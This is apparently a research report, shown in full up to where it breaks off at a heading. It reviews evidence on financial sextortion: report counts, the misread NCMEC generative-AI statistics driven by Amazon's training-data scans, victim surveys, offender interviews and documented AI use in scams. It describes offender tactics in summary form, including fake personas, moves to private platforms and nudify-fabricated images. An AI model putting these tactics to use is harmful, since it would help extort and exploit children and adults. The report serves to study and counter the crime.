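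| Half-year | Financial sextortion reports |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 13,842 |
| July to December 2024 | About 22,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 23,593 |
| July to December 2025 | About 26,400 |

The biggest jump came in the half-year after the Act passed. Using the older total for 2024 would make the second figure about 19,000, and this jump would still be the biggest. A one-off change in reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a burst of offending at the same time. The first-half figure rose 70% year on year, and most of that rise had happened by the end of 2024.

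The monthly average has kept growing, from about 4,400 in late 2025 to at least 5,000 in 2026. A one-off jump from the law change two years earlier cannot easily explain this continued rise.

### Counts from the UK, Australia and the FBI

Report Remove, the British service for children whose intimate images are online or might end up there, received 394 reports of blackmail in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Boys aged 14 to 17 were 98% of the victims, according to The Guardian's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026). NCMEC's number is far larger, partly because Report Remove's reports come from children themselves and not from companies.

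Australia's eSafety received more than 3,300 reports of sextortion from adults and children in 2025. According to eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion*, 86% of the reports came from males, and men aged 18 to 24 made 42% of all reports. The past-year rates in the Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds imply that only about 65% of recent victims were male. The age groups differ, but the gap suggests that male victims, or victims of financial sextortion, are more likely to contact the regulator. A woman whose ex-boyfriend is threatening her may go to the police or a domestic violence service instead, or may not report it at all.

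eSafety also warns that offenders use generative AI to create attractive fake characters and correct their scripts, but gives no figure for how many reports involve either.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from people of all ages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025. About 64,000 of them gave an age:

| Age | Submissions | Average loss |
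|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $115 |
| 20 to 29 | 22,061 | $330 |
| 30 to 39 | 11,855 | $680 |
| 40 to 49 | 7,791 | $835 |
| 50 to 59 | 5,139 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $2,433 |

The averages are the total losses reported to the FBI divided by the number of submissions, so they include people who paid nothing. Among all the people who gave an age, more than four in five were 20 or older. News coverage of sextortion focuses on teenage boys, partly because the most-quoted statistics come from a hotline for children.

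Adding these counts together would count some cases more than once. The FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC. The same person may also complain to the FBI more than once. A child may report one offender to every platform involved, and each platform may then file its own report.

### What the reports say about the crime

Thorn and NCMEC analysed the text of sextortion reports from August 2020 to August 2023. They sampled four two-week windows a year, which contained more than 15 million CyberTipline reports of all kinds. They used machine learning to find reports similar to those NCMEC's analysts had already labelled as sextortion, then checked these by hand. For the 2022 windows, this produced 4,366 sextortion reports, only 44% of which the analysts had previously labelled as sextortion. A published count therefore depends on how thoroughly the existing reports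 were searched.

In the last year of the data, sextortion reports averaged 812 a week. In 348 of these, the offender explicitly demanded money. Thorn classed another 208 as probably financial because they were linked to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire, where much of the organised blackmail originates. In most of the rest, the demand was unclear, and a small group involved demands for images or a relationship. In reports that gave the victim's age and sex, 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17.

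Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire accounted for 47% of the reports linked to a country. The country field usually gives the offender's location, but gives the victim's if that is the only one known. Since most victims live elsewhere, the share of offenders in those two countries may well be higher.

Some of the findings are useful as a baseline, because the data end less than a year after the first popular chatbots came out. Offenders were already sending identical threats to different victims, and 36% of the reports with chat logs were in languages other than English, including French, Tagalog, Spanish and German. An AI system that writes or translates threats would therefore do what many offenders could already do by copying and pasting. It might help more with the unscripted parts of a conversation.

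The median payment that victims mentioned was $100, and the median demand was $390. Of those who mentioned paying, 27% described further demands, compared with 93% in the Canadian analysis of Reddit posts. The Reddit figure is probably too high, but 27% is probably too low, because reports don't include demands made after they were filed.

#### Fake images before nudify tools became common

Sixty-nine percent of the reports contained no information about how the offender got the image. Most of the other 31% involved an offender who offered to trade nude pictures, usually while posing as another teenager. In 11%, the child had sent nothing and the offender used an image that was fake in some way.

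That 11% covers more than AI-generated images. In most of these cases, the offender used a nude photo of someone else, with no face visible, and threatened to send it out alongside an ordinary picture of the child. The rest involved an altered or generated image, including faces pasted on with a photo editor. Fabricated images therefore appeared in less than 5.5% of the reports with any information, and less than 2% of all the reports. Thorn acknowledges that some victims may also have said a real image was fake out of embarrassment.

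In Thorn's survey a year later, 13% of victims said the offender had used AI to make a deepfake nude. This figure can't be compared directly with the under 5.5% found in the reports, because the survey covered every kind of sextortion and included a direct question about AI, while the reports mostly concern financial cases and contain only what someone chose to write down. A fair comparison would require coding CyberTipline reports from 2025 or 2026 in the same way. Thorn and NCMEC already have the method, and the results would show whether fabricated images have replaced the borrowed photos.

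### The 1.5 million AI reports that were mostly something else

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, the use of AI to exploit children rose about 300-fold in two years.

More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. The company had been collecting publicly available material from the internet to train its AI models, and it scanned this material for known CSAM. This kind of scan compares a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, with the hashes of abuse images that specialists have already identified. Amazon says it found 1,098,047 possible matches, removed them before training and reported them to NCMEC.

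The typical "AI report" of 2025 concerned an existing image of a real child that Amazon had found online. It was linked to AI because Amazon wanted the data for an AI model. A spokesperson said none of Amazon's reports were of AI-generated material, according to the Bloomberg investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The reports also contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

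#### How the misreading happened

In September 2025, NCMEC published an article with figures for the first half of the year. Reports labelled "Generative Artificial Intelligence" had risen from 6,835 to 440,419, a 64-fold increase. The article explained that offenders were using AI to make explicit images from children's public photos and blackmail the children, and it quoted an NCMEC executive who said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". It did not mention Amazon or training data, so readers could reasonably assume that the 440,419 reports were about this kind of abuse.

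Amazon filed about 380,000 reports in that half-year, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law whose researcher had publicly wondered what the number meant. The explanation came only in January 2026, in Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*, which covered the same discovery, still described 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as reports of AI-generated abuse material.

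Without Amazon, the half-year count would be about 60,000, or 105,000 if MediaPost's higher total is right. That is still at least eight times the figure for the previous year. Some of this increase also reflects a change in which companies were reporting. Coffren told the Senate that a handful of AI companies had begun to screen for known CSAM, and Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* attributes part of the earlier rise, from 4,700 to 67,000, to new reporting by AI companies.

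NCMEC has since separated Amazon's reports from the others. One version of its generative AI page gives a 2025 total of 1.5 million, while another, *Generative AI*, gives "more than 400,000".

#### What the other 400,000 contain

Excluding Amazon's reports, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed AI-made CSAM, generated it or tried to generate it. This is the best single figure for how often companies catch people using AI in this way. NCMEC's finer breakdown counts only a little over 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed such material, which suggests that most of the 182,000 were attempts of some kind. More than 12,000 other reports came from companies that, like Amazon, found CSAM in training data.

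None of these figures counts sextortion. A man who generates abuse images for himself and never contacts a child belongs in the 182,000. An offender who threatens a boy on Instagram with a nudified photo may not, because Instagram's moderators may not know how the photo was made. They would report the case as sextortion, possibly without mentioning AI. The 182,000 is therefore not an upper limit on the number of sextortion cases that involved AI.

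### How many sextortion reports mention AI

According to Coffren's testimony, NCMEC received 75 reports from members of the public in the first half of 2025 in which an offender had used generative AI for financial sextortion. This figure covers the same six months as the 440,419 and is much more relevant, but it received far less attention.

The 75 reports exclude those from companies, so dividing 75 by all 23,593 financial sextortion reports would be misleading. If the public filed about 15% of the 23,593, as in the years Thorn studied, there were around 3,500 public reports, and AI featured in about 2% of them.

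The FBI's figures give a similar rate. The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, and it tagged 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, or 2.0%. Extortion includes threats that do not involve intimate images, and the FBI does not publish the number for sextortion alone.

Both rates depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. Of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost $632 million, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The share could also be small because most of the scammers did not use AI.

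Two per cent is best treated as a rough minimum for visible uses of AI, such as fabricated images. It is almost no help in estimating the use of AI-written messages, which are as hard to detect from reports as from surveys.

Reports are better evidence that financial sextortion has grown than that AI contributed to the growth. NCMEC's count rose by 37% in 2025 and Report Remove's by 34%, although the two systems have little in common. American companies file most of NCMEC's reports, under a law that the REPORT Act had recently changed. That Act places no duty on the British children who file reports with Report Remove. Greater awareness could have raised both counts, since a boy who has heard of sextortion at school is more likely to know where to report it. But the US survey series also found a large rise between 2019 and 2025, and teenagers could answer that survey without knowing of any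 hotline. Some of the growth is very probably real, but little in the reports links it to AI.

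## Case files, victims' posts and interviews with offenders

Hotline reports show that financial sextortion is growing, but they contain little detail about how a case develops. Court records, victims' accounts and interviews with offenders contain more, including where the conversation moved and what happened after a payment. These cases are rarely typical, however, because court records cover only offenders the police found, and forum posts come only from victims who wanted to write them.

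### Offenders in court records

O'Malley and Holt identified their four offender groups (minor-focused, intimately violent, transnational and cybercrime) from news articles and court documents on 152 cases between 2008 and 2018. The offender focused on minors in 80 of these cases, according to *The impacts of sexual extortion on minors*, a 2025 Australian Institute of Criminology review by Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues.

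Transnational offenders showed no interest in further images. O'Malley told MSUToday that offenders who wanted money almost always targeted men, and that men were not harassed for as long as minors were. Some minor-focused offenders forced their victims to abuse other children, then frightened them further with the threat of prosecution, which gave the offenders new leverage for their next demand.

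The typology fits today's cases less well. If a man in Lagos blackmails a 16-year-old Canadian boy for money, the case is both transnational and minor-focused, and such cases became common only after the period the records cover. The groups overlap because each is defined by a different feature: the victim's age, the offender's relationship to the victim, the technique or the offender's location. To study what AI adds, it would be better to record these features separately for each case, along with what the offender demanded.

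The 80 cases involving minors also do not show that about half of all offenders target minors, because police concentrate on crimes against children and men are less likely than other victims to go to the police. Even among the US school students who said they had experienced sextortion in Patchin and Hinduja's 2016 survey, only 6.9% had told the police.

Most cases that do reach the police remain unsolved, especially when the offender is abroad. Journalists and private researchers now do some of the tracing. Nearly two years after a teenage victim's death, a BBC reporter followed an internet address left by the offender to several places in Nigeria. 404 Media's *How Cyber Sleuths Tracked a Nigerian Scammer to His Doorstep* describes a similar trip by the founder of an anti-scam organisation and Paul Raffile, a cybercrime researcher who specialises in sextortion.

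### A decade of reports to a support forum

The largest collection of detailed cases comes from Scam Survivors, an online support community for victims of fraud. In *Online sextortion*, Edwards and Hollely (2023) analysed 23,705 anonymous reports that victims submitted between early 2013 and July 2023. The form had up to 19 questions, which victims answered mostly in their own words.

Offenders' tactics were "remarkably standardised", even as the platforms they used changed. About 88% of offenders appeared to be in their twenties, and 88% of the names whose gender the researchers could infer were female. Of the 4,427 victims who answered a question about first contact, 81% said the offender had started the conversation.

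In 17,833 reports, or 75%, the victim named a second platform that the offender had moved the conversation to. The true share could be higher, because some victims may have left the question blank. Skype was the destination in 63% of the answers, which shows that much of the data is old.

Wyss and colleagues rely on this finding to describe sextortion before generative AI. If they are right that a fabricated image makes the courtship unnecessary, fewer victims should now report being moved to a second platform. Edwards and Hollely published their data, so other researchers could compare it with reports made since July 2023. They would have to allow for changes to the platforms, since an offender has less reason to leave a platform that has added picture messages.

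The forum reports also help define the baseline for AI-generated video. Offenders already had software that made recorded video look like a live webcam. AI-generated video might be more convincing, but it should be compared with that software, not with a stolen photo alone.

Edwards and Hollely propose adding spammers to O'Malley and Holt's typology of sextortion offenders. Spammers send threats by bulk email, don't need to converse with victims, have no images of them, and collect payment in cryptocurrency. Automation had therefore made it easy to threaten huge numbers of people well before language models could write the messages.

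The reports come from a narrow group of victims. Over 19,000 described financial motives and 25 described sexual ones. In the Australian survey, by contrast, demands for intimate material were almost as common as demands for money. Scam Survivors also warns that it will not help anyone who knowingly had sexual conversations with a minor, which may discourage teenagers from reporting too.

### What victims tell each other

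The Canadian Centre for Child Protection studied 478 posts from the Reddit forum r/Sextortion, and 98% of the victims were male. According to Ray and Henry's summary, someone posing as a girl or woman usually made contact on Instagram, moved the conversation to Snapchat, obtained a nude picture and then demanded money. Many victims had turned to cybersecurity or reputation-management companies and were disappointed with the help they got.

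The Centre's hotline data show a similar route but a wider range of demands. According to Cybertip.ca's *Online Harms*, the hotline received more than 2,300 sextortion reports in 2024, and 83% of victims whose gender was known were male. As in the surveys, offenders typically demanded money from boys and more images from girls. A study based only on the Reddit posts would almost entirely miss what happens to girls.

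Alsoubai and colleagues (2022) studied a peer support platform for teenagers. They classed 3,767 of 45,955 posts by users aged 13 to 17 (8.2%) as being about harassment or sextortion. This percentage is not a sextortion rate, because the category includes other harassment and one person can write many posts. Victims described fear, shame and helplessness.

Their definition of sextortion mentions demands for more pictures, sex or "other favours", but not money, while the Canadian study was about financial sextortion. The two sets of posts therefore describe largely different crimes, and combining them would not give a representative picture of either.

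Cassandra Cross and two colleagues found a slower kind of sextortion in 258 reports of romance fraud to Scamwatch, an Australian reporting service. About three quarters of the victims were men. The offender usually built a relationship first, then turned to sextortion as the fraud escalated. In *To pay or not to pay*, Cross, Holt and Holt (2025) caution that little is known about who these victims are or how much they stand to lose.

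### Four meanings of "escalation"

"Escalation" often means that threats change in nature and become more intense and frequent after a victim complies, as Michigan State University describes it. But people also use the word for a quick first threat, a move to a private chat or the release of an image. AI could affect one of these without affecting the others, so researchers need to measure each one separately.

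#### Time to the first threat

Case material contains surprisingly little evidence of how quickly offenders move from first contact to first threat. The Scam Survivors form, for example, has no question about this. Surveys do include one, and the answers range from under three hours to more than a month.

The cases help explain this range. A webcam blackmailer can make the threat as soon as there is a recording, while a romance fraudster may already be getting money by other means and has less reason to hurry, so an average across both would not describe either type of case.

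#### Demands after compliance

In a 2017 Thorn survey included in Wolbers and colleagues' review, threats continued for 64% of the victims who complied. That share falls between the rates of further demands in the Reddit posts and in CyberTipline reports. The measures differ because an offender can repeat a threat without making a further demand.

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, examined payments linked to the financial sextortion of children. Victims typically paid $50 to $1,500, in one payment or in instalments, before they ran out of money, and some paid as much as $10,000. In some cases, the demands may have stopped only because the victim could not pay more.

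These amounts are much larger than those in the Australian adolescent survey. AUSTRAC works from financial transactions, so it may be more likely to notice large or repeated payments than a single gift card.

#### Moves to private channels

Offenders often move victims to another platform before making any threat, so the move is not a sign that the offender has become more aggressive. It mainly limits what other people can see. NCMEC's Lauren Coffren told AP that offenders immediately try to take children to places where their messages may go undetected, and that this makes cases very difficult to piece together (*Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026).

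An AI developer whose chatbot handled only the friendly messages would likewise find no threat in its logs.

#### Release of the images

Two surveys in the Australian review found that offenders had shared the victim's images in about a quarter of cases. One of them, by Wolak and colleagues (2018), also found that offenders had carried out some kind of threat in 47.2% of cases. That figure includes threats such as stalking or getting the victim into trouble at school, so it doesn't measure how often offenders released images.

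Even the figure of a quarter may not apply to financial sextortion today. The surveys were done before organised groups began targeting teenage boys on a large scale, and partners or acquaintances were responsible for many of the cases. In Thorn's 2024 survey, victims who knew the offender only online were much less likely than others to be aware of any threat being carried out.

Victims often do not know whether anyone else has seen the images. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report* covers 127 clients of a British helpline, about 85% of them men. Of all the clients, 54% were unsure whether their material had become public. If an offender sends a picture to a cousin who never mentions it, the victim may honestly report in a survey that it was not shared.

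Studies can also overcount how often offenders share videos with other people. In the Scam Survivors data, 4,210 victims answered a question about where the offender had posted the video to make the threat credible. At least 17.6% of them said the offender had sent it directly to them. This proves that the offender has the video, but it is not the same as sending it to the victim's family.

### Paying and refusing

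Based on the case material, victims have good reason to expect further demands after they pay. The material is much weaker evidence on whether refusing is safer, because that comparison would require the same information about people who refused.

Thorn found that threats continued for 64% of the victims who complied. If they also continued for 64% of those who refused, complying made no difference. If the rate among those who refused was 30%, complying was associated with a worse outcome, and if it was 90%, with a better one.

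Even that comparison could mislead, because a boy is more likely to pay if the offender has a real picture and the names of his relatives, and more likely to ignore a threat that looks like a bluff. Boys who pay might then face more threats than those who refuse because their offenders were more dangerous to begin with.

The type of compliance also matters. Sending another intimate image gives the offender more material for blackmail, while sending money shows that the victim can pay and is frightened enough to do so. Studies that group both under "complied" could miss a difference between them.

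A hotline could improve the evidence by asking each caller whether they had paid and what material the offender had, then following up a month later. Comparing callers in similar situations would not prove cause and effect, but it would be much better than comparing people who choose to post. For now, the argument for refusing to pay rests mainly on evidence that paying often fails to end the threats, not on evidence that refusing prevents the release of the images.

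### How offenders learn

In November 2026, AP and FRONTLINE published interviews with "Yahoo Boys", the Nigerian name for online scammers. One was Ayomide, a computer science student in his early twenties who had blackmailed a Canadian teenager while pretending to be a young woman. The boy sent $500 and asked whether they were finished. Ayomide kept demanding more, and the boy paid nearly $2,000 in all, according to NigerianEye's *How Nigerian student reportedly blackmailed Canadian teen with unclad photos* (2026).

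Ayomide and the other scammers the reporters met had learned blackmail from friends. Ayomide was also an apprentice at a barbershop, and said he would rather cut hair but could not make enough money from it. More than 90% of Nigerian workers lack stable, formal jobs.

Other beginners join a "Hustle Kingdom", a group of young men who live and work together under an experienced scammer. The leader trains them and takes a cut of their earnings. Some mentors also impose debts on recruits, which makes it hard for them to leave, according to the BBC investigation republished by GhanaWeb (2025). Universities have also become places where students learn to scam.

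ADF's *Nigeria's Hustle Kingdom Trains Future Generations of Cybercriminals* (2024) reports that recruits to these groups are often as young as 12. This claim is about online fraud in general, and many of the recruits may never commit sextortion. The leader of the group that the BBC visited said its members mainly ran romance scams and considered sextortion shameful, but a Lagos criminologist told FRONTLINE that there was pride and "no shame" in being a Yahoo Boy. Both could be right if scammers respect fraud in general but look down on sextortion. The leader also had an obvious reason to deny the worse crime to a reporter.

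The interviews suggest that beginners are already fairly capable without AI, since blackmail scripts and advice circulate openly online and among friends. An AI agent that handled whole conversations would compete with young men who have few other ways to earn money and may keep only part of the proceeds.

AP and FRONTLINE had both Ayomide's chat histories and the victim's account, which makes this case much better evidence than an unsupported confession. But he shared histories from only some of his successful scams. According to NigerianEye, he followed hundreds of foreign men and boys and started conversations with those who followed him back. Chats from successful scams don't show how many people ignored him, became suspicious or refused to pay, and we need those numbers to estimate how much an agent could increase his income.

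Offenders who agree to be interviewed are probably not typical. A student who feels guilty may be more willing to talk than the head of a profitable operation. Ayomide said he felt bad about what he had done, but his victim told AP that he could not take seriously an apology from a "master manipulator".

### Organised groups

FRONTLINE reports that, according to Interpol and the nonprofit International Justice Mission, sextortion's profits have attracted the attention of organised criminal groups in West Africa and Southeast Asia. The Mission traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. This is evidence that larger groups are involved, but it does not show what share of the crime they commit.

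Sextortion operations outside compounds can also divide up the work. In one US case, the prosecutor called one man the "driving force" behind the scheme, and his co-defendant pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The co-defendant was sentenced to five years in prison, according to Peoples Gazette, a Nigerian news outlet. AP found that scammers in Nigeria were using other people's payment accounts to move victims' money across borders.

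AI could make one of these jobs easier without affecting the others. Faster conversations would help a group little if it already has more victims willing to pay than it can collect from, but they could help a lot if it has plenty of payment accounts and too few people to write messages. A test of a lone beginner would miss such differences. It would also miss that a group could have one person adapt software for everyone else to use.

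Organised sextortion is not always financial. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a network of Telegram chatrooms where participants coerced victims, including minors, and shared the resulting material. Two university students investigating illegal filming uncovered the network in July 2019. The encrypted service let the perpetrators coordinate many participants and control victims on a large scale, years before the first popular chatbots.

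### Harm to minors

The Australian review searched 20 years of research on how sextortion affects people under 18. Of 1,738 records, only 12 studies qualified, and the oldest was from 2016. Eight came from the US, two from Israel, and one each from Australia and the UK. The studies were too different to combine into a single estimate, so the reviewers summarised them individually.

Fear, shame, anxiety and loneliness were common. Two of the surveys also measured practical consequences:

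| Consequence | Wolak and colleagues, 2018 | Thorn's 2017 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a friend or family relationship | 46% | Not given in the review |
| Sought mental health or medical care | 28.7% | About 1 in 3 |
| Missed or changed school | 13.6% | About 1 in 8 |
| Had work disrupted | About 8% | Not given in the review |
| Moved home | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

Both surveys recruited people because they had experienced sextortion. If those with the worst experiences were more willing to take part, the percentages are too high for victims in general. If some victims were too distressed to take part, their absence would bias the percentages downward.

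In the survey by Wolak and colleagues, threats continued for more than six months for 26.9% of victims and ended within a week for 17.0%. Threats of physical or sexual violence were made against 29.2% of victims. But only 4% had received demands for money, so these figures mainly describe coercive sextortion and should not be used to predict how long a financial case lasts.

A few victims said that police had considered charging them with CSAM offences over images of themselves. A child who fears being charged has a reason not to report the offender, and the offender can exploit that fear.

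In NCMEC's analysis of 1,428 CyberTipline reports from 2013 to 2016, 4% of victims had harmed themselves or had threatened or attempted suicide. According to FRONTLINE, Raffile has counted more than 60 people under 18 worldwide who have died by suicide after financial sextortion since the end of 2021. A count like this can include only deaths that someone has publicly linked to the crime.

The effect of sextortion is harder to separate from that of other abuse, because many victims experience several kinds at once. Ray and Henry's review includes two Spanish surveys of adolescents with different results. One, with 1,820 participants, linked sextortion to symptoms of depression and anxiety. The other, with 1,779, found that other kinds of online sexual victimisation had a significant effect on mental health but sextortion did not. The result may depend on which other kinds of abuse a study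 takes into account.

The Australian reviewers ran their search in December 2023, so their evidence comes almost entirely from before generative AI was widely available. That evidence is not enough to determine whether a fabricated image does less harm than a real one. A victim who never sent a picture may feel less self-blame, but could still lose friends or change schools if other people believed the fake.

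## Documented cases of offenders using AI

Most of the case files and interviews above either predate generative AI or show no sign of it. Since 2023, police, hotlines, prosecutors and AI companies have described offenders who use it, but their evidence varies. An AI company can confirm that a scammer used its chatbot by reading what he typed. When victims or police officers conclude from looking at a picture that AI made it, they are making an inference, though often a correct one. Some officials assume in their statements that AI explains a rise in sextortion, but describe no cases.

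### Fabricated images of minors

Offenders were blackmailing teenagers with fake images before today's image generators existed. In an alert from around 2021, Cybertip.ca described offenders who put a young person's face into a nude photo or video and then demanded money or gift cards.

In a June 2023 public warning, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, the FBI said that more sextortion victims had been reporting the use of fake images or videos since April. The offenders demanded money or real sexual images. The FBI linked the problem to better and more accessible AI tools, but it gave no numbers and relied on reports from victims, who often cannot tell what software made an image. Financial sextortion was also growing at the time, which would have increased the number of cases involving fakes even if the share of cases involving fakes had stayed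 the same.

IWF (2026) describes an offender manual of more than 210 pages, which the IWF downloaded in February 2024 after a report from the public. The manual's author recommended using a nudify tool to fabricate a nude image of a child, then using the image to blackmail the child into sending real ones. The author also claimed to have blackmailed 13-year-old girls into sending intimate images, but the claim is unverified and does not establish that the author used AI on those girls. The manual shows that at least one offender had thought of this use of AI and was teaching it to others.

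IWF has also seen at least two realistic pornographic videos that young people submitted to Report Remove, each apparently generated from an ordinary clothed selfie. These videos fairly clearly involved AI, but neither young person left a comment, so it is unclear whether anyone had blackmailed them. Other reports to IWF did involve blackmail, from girls who were terrified that extortionists would send altered nude images to their parents or friends. IWF says those cases also involved AI, but does not explain how it knows.

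The strongest claim that offenders have changed their methods comes from Canada. Desai reports that, according to Cybertip.ca, offenders increasingly fabricate pictures of teenagers instead of tricking them into sending one, often using only a profile photo. Many teenagers said they had paid. This supports Wyss and colleagues' argument that offenders can use a fabricated image instead of courting the victim, and it suggests that a fake can work as leverage. But "many" is the only indication of scale, and teenagers who dismiss an obvious fake have little reason to contact a tipline.

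The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs the tipline, said in *AI deepfakes* (2024) that offenders were already using AI images to extort money from boys and more sexual images from girls. The Centre had processed close to 4,000 sexual deepfakes of young people in a year, but that count does not show how many of them offenders used for blackmail.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* mentions cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, so the offender fabricated one and used it to demand explicit images. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, NCMEC's Fallon McNulty describes children who received a fake made from their profile picture, though they had never spoken to the offender before.

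AI could add victims in two situations. When a child refuses to send a nude image, an offender can use a fake to continue an attempt that might otherwise have failed. When there has been no earlier contact, an offender can use a fake to threaten a child who would never have replied to a stranger. Offenders could already do both by passing off someone else's nude photo as the child's, so the baseline for measuring AI's effect includes that tactic.

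McNulty also says that NCMEC noticed blackmail getting much faster in late 2023, with contact shrinking from days or even years to hours. AI may have contributed, but so may the spread of organised financial sextortion.

Sometimes a victim's family cannot be sure whether the offender used AI. A Kentucky teenager died by suicide in 2025, and his parents found messages demanding $3,000 to keep a nude image of him private. RTÉ's *Sextortion scams increase with rise of AI 'nudify' apps* describes the image as "apparently" AI-generated, and US investigators were still looking into the case.

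### Two criminal cases with adult victims

Criminal investigations can produce better evidence, because police may find the original photo, the fabricated image and the software on a suspect's device.

In late November 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged a 44-year-old Tel Aviv man with extortion and sexual harassment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State indicts Tel Aviv man for using AI-generated sexual images for blackmail*. They allege that he took photos of many women from Facebook and Instagram, used AI software to turn the photos into sexual images and videos, and in most cases threatened to distribute these unless the women met his demands. He allegedly carried out the threat in several cases. The article does not specify his demands, so it is unclear whether this was financial or coercive sextortion.

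He also allegedly contacted other women through fake WhatsApp profiles that used some victims' names and photos, a step that did not require AI.

The second case is from Delhi, where police arrested a 30-year-old man in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026), a stranger sent a 19-year-old woman an altered image of herself and demanded 30,000 rupees to delete it, which her family paid. Months later he allegedly asked for more, and she sent another 10,000 rupees. He then made further demands and pressed her for the contact details of other young women.

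The family paid even though the picture was fake, and the demands continued, as they often do with real pictures. AI may not have been necessary, since police described the image as both AI-generated and "morphed", a word that people in India also use for ordinary photo editing.

Courts have not yet tested the evidence in either case. Both men allegedly used photos to target women, without a long conversation first, so the cases provide little evidence about what a conversational agent could add.

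### Warnings from INTERPOL and eSafety

In March, INTERPOL (2026) warned that criminals were systematically building sextortion into romance and investment scams, often with scripts and AI-generated content. ThePrint's *AI-powered sextortion seeing a surge worldwide due to its ‘effectiveness’* (2026) quotes the assessment behind this warning. INTERPOL had seen growing reports of financial sextortion in every region over two years, mainly with adult victims, and judged that the surge was "likely" due to how easy and effective AI makes the crime. INTERPOL inferred this cause without giving a count of cases in which offenders used AI.

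INTERPOL also said that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Even for fraud, this figure doesn't show that AI caused the higher profits, because large, well-funded groups may adopt AI sooner and would probably have earned more than small groups even without AI.

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) states that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". These are probably percentages of the 36 countries that took part in INTERPOL's survey, not of cases, because a single case cannot involve AI "occasionally". The percentages also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%.

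If that is right, 20 countries reported seeing criminals use AI at least occasionally, which might mean only one case in a thousand in each country. But in August, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa.

The announcement also mentions 600,000 "sextortion detections", in a sentence about how deepfakes often facilitate sextortion and harassment. According to the full report, the security company TrendAI recorded these detections, and most were mass emails demanding cryptocurrency, sent through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The senders are the spammers that Edwards and Hollely describe, who did not need generative AI.

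INTERPOL also says that losses among young victims in Ghana rose fivefold in 2025, largely because of deepfakes. It cites an opinion article in a Ghanaian newspaper.

The regulator eSafety warns that offenders use generative AI to invent characters and correct their scripts. This is plausible, especially for offenders working in a second language, but eSafety's examples of threats, taken from victims' screenshots, still contain misspellings and broken grammar. Those offenders either did not use AI for their threats or did not care about the mistakes. Polished writing is probably more useful for winning a victim's trust than for frightening someone who is already panicking.

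### What AI companies can see

The best proof that criminals use conversational agents comes from AI companies, and it concerns scams that are similar to sextortion.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media adverts led them to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where human staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated software. A human "mentor" eventually pressed each target for larger and larger payments.

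In this confirmed case, scammers used a conversational agent at first contact and while winning trust, including in sexual conversation. It was not sextortion, because they charged made-up fees and did not threaten to release intimate images. OpenAI also considered the mix of an automated chatbot and manual prompting unusual.

The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and had no way to measure how much the scammers would have made without AI. It thought targeted adverts were a key reason people engaged with the scam.

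OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another Cambodian network, whose members used ChatGPT to support fake dating profiles, write and translate messages, and create job adverts for "chatters", people who would talk to targets. The group was still hiring humans to hold conversations even though it had a capable chatbot. Some of its workers appeared to be trafficking victims who owed the group money. A group that can force people to work for very little saves less by replacing them with software than an ordinary business would.

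OpenAI's earlier reports also mention translation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), a romance-baiting network used translation to reach people on several social media platforms. *Scam operations* (2025) also describes networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The Nigerian networks are relevant because many sextortion offenders work in Nigeria, but the reported activity was online fraud in general.

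An AI company can see what people type into its products and what its models produce, but it usually cannot see whether the scammer sent the message, how the victim replied or whether anyone paid. A messaging company can notice when an account contacts many strangers or attracts complaints. OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding malicious users who appeared to use several AI models. If a group writes its messages with one company's chatbot and fabricates images with another's software, neither company may recognise the activity as sextortion. If an offender runs a model on their own computer, no company has logs of its use.

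*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. This claim has the same problem. OpenAI is more likely to miss the scammers, because a request for a friendly reply in Indonesian doesn't reveal its purpose as clearly as a question about whether a message is a scam.

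### How far criminal forums have adopted AI

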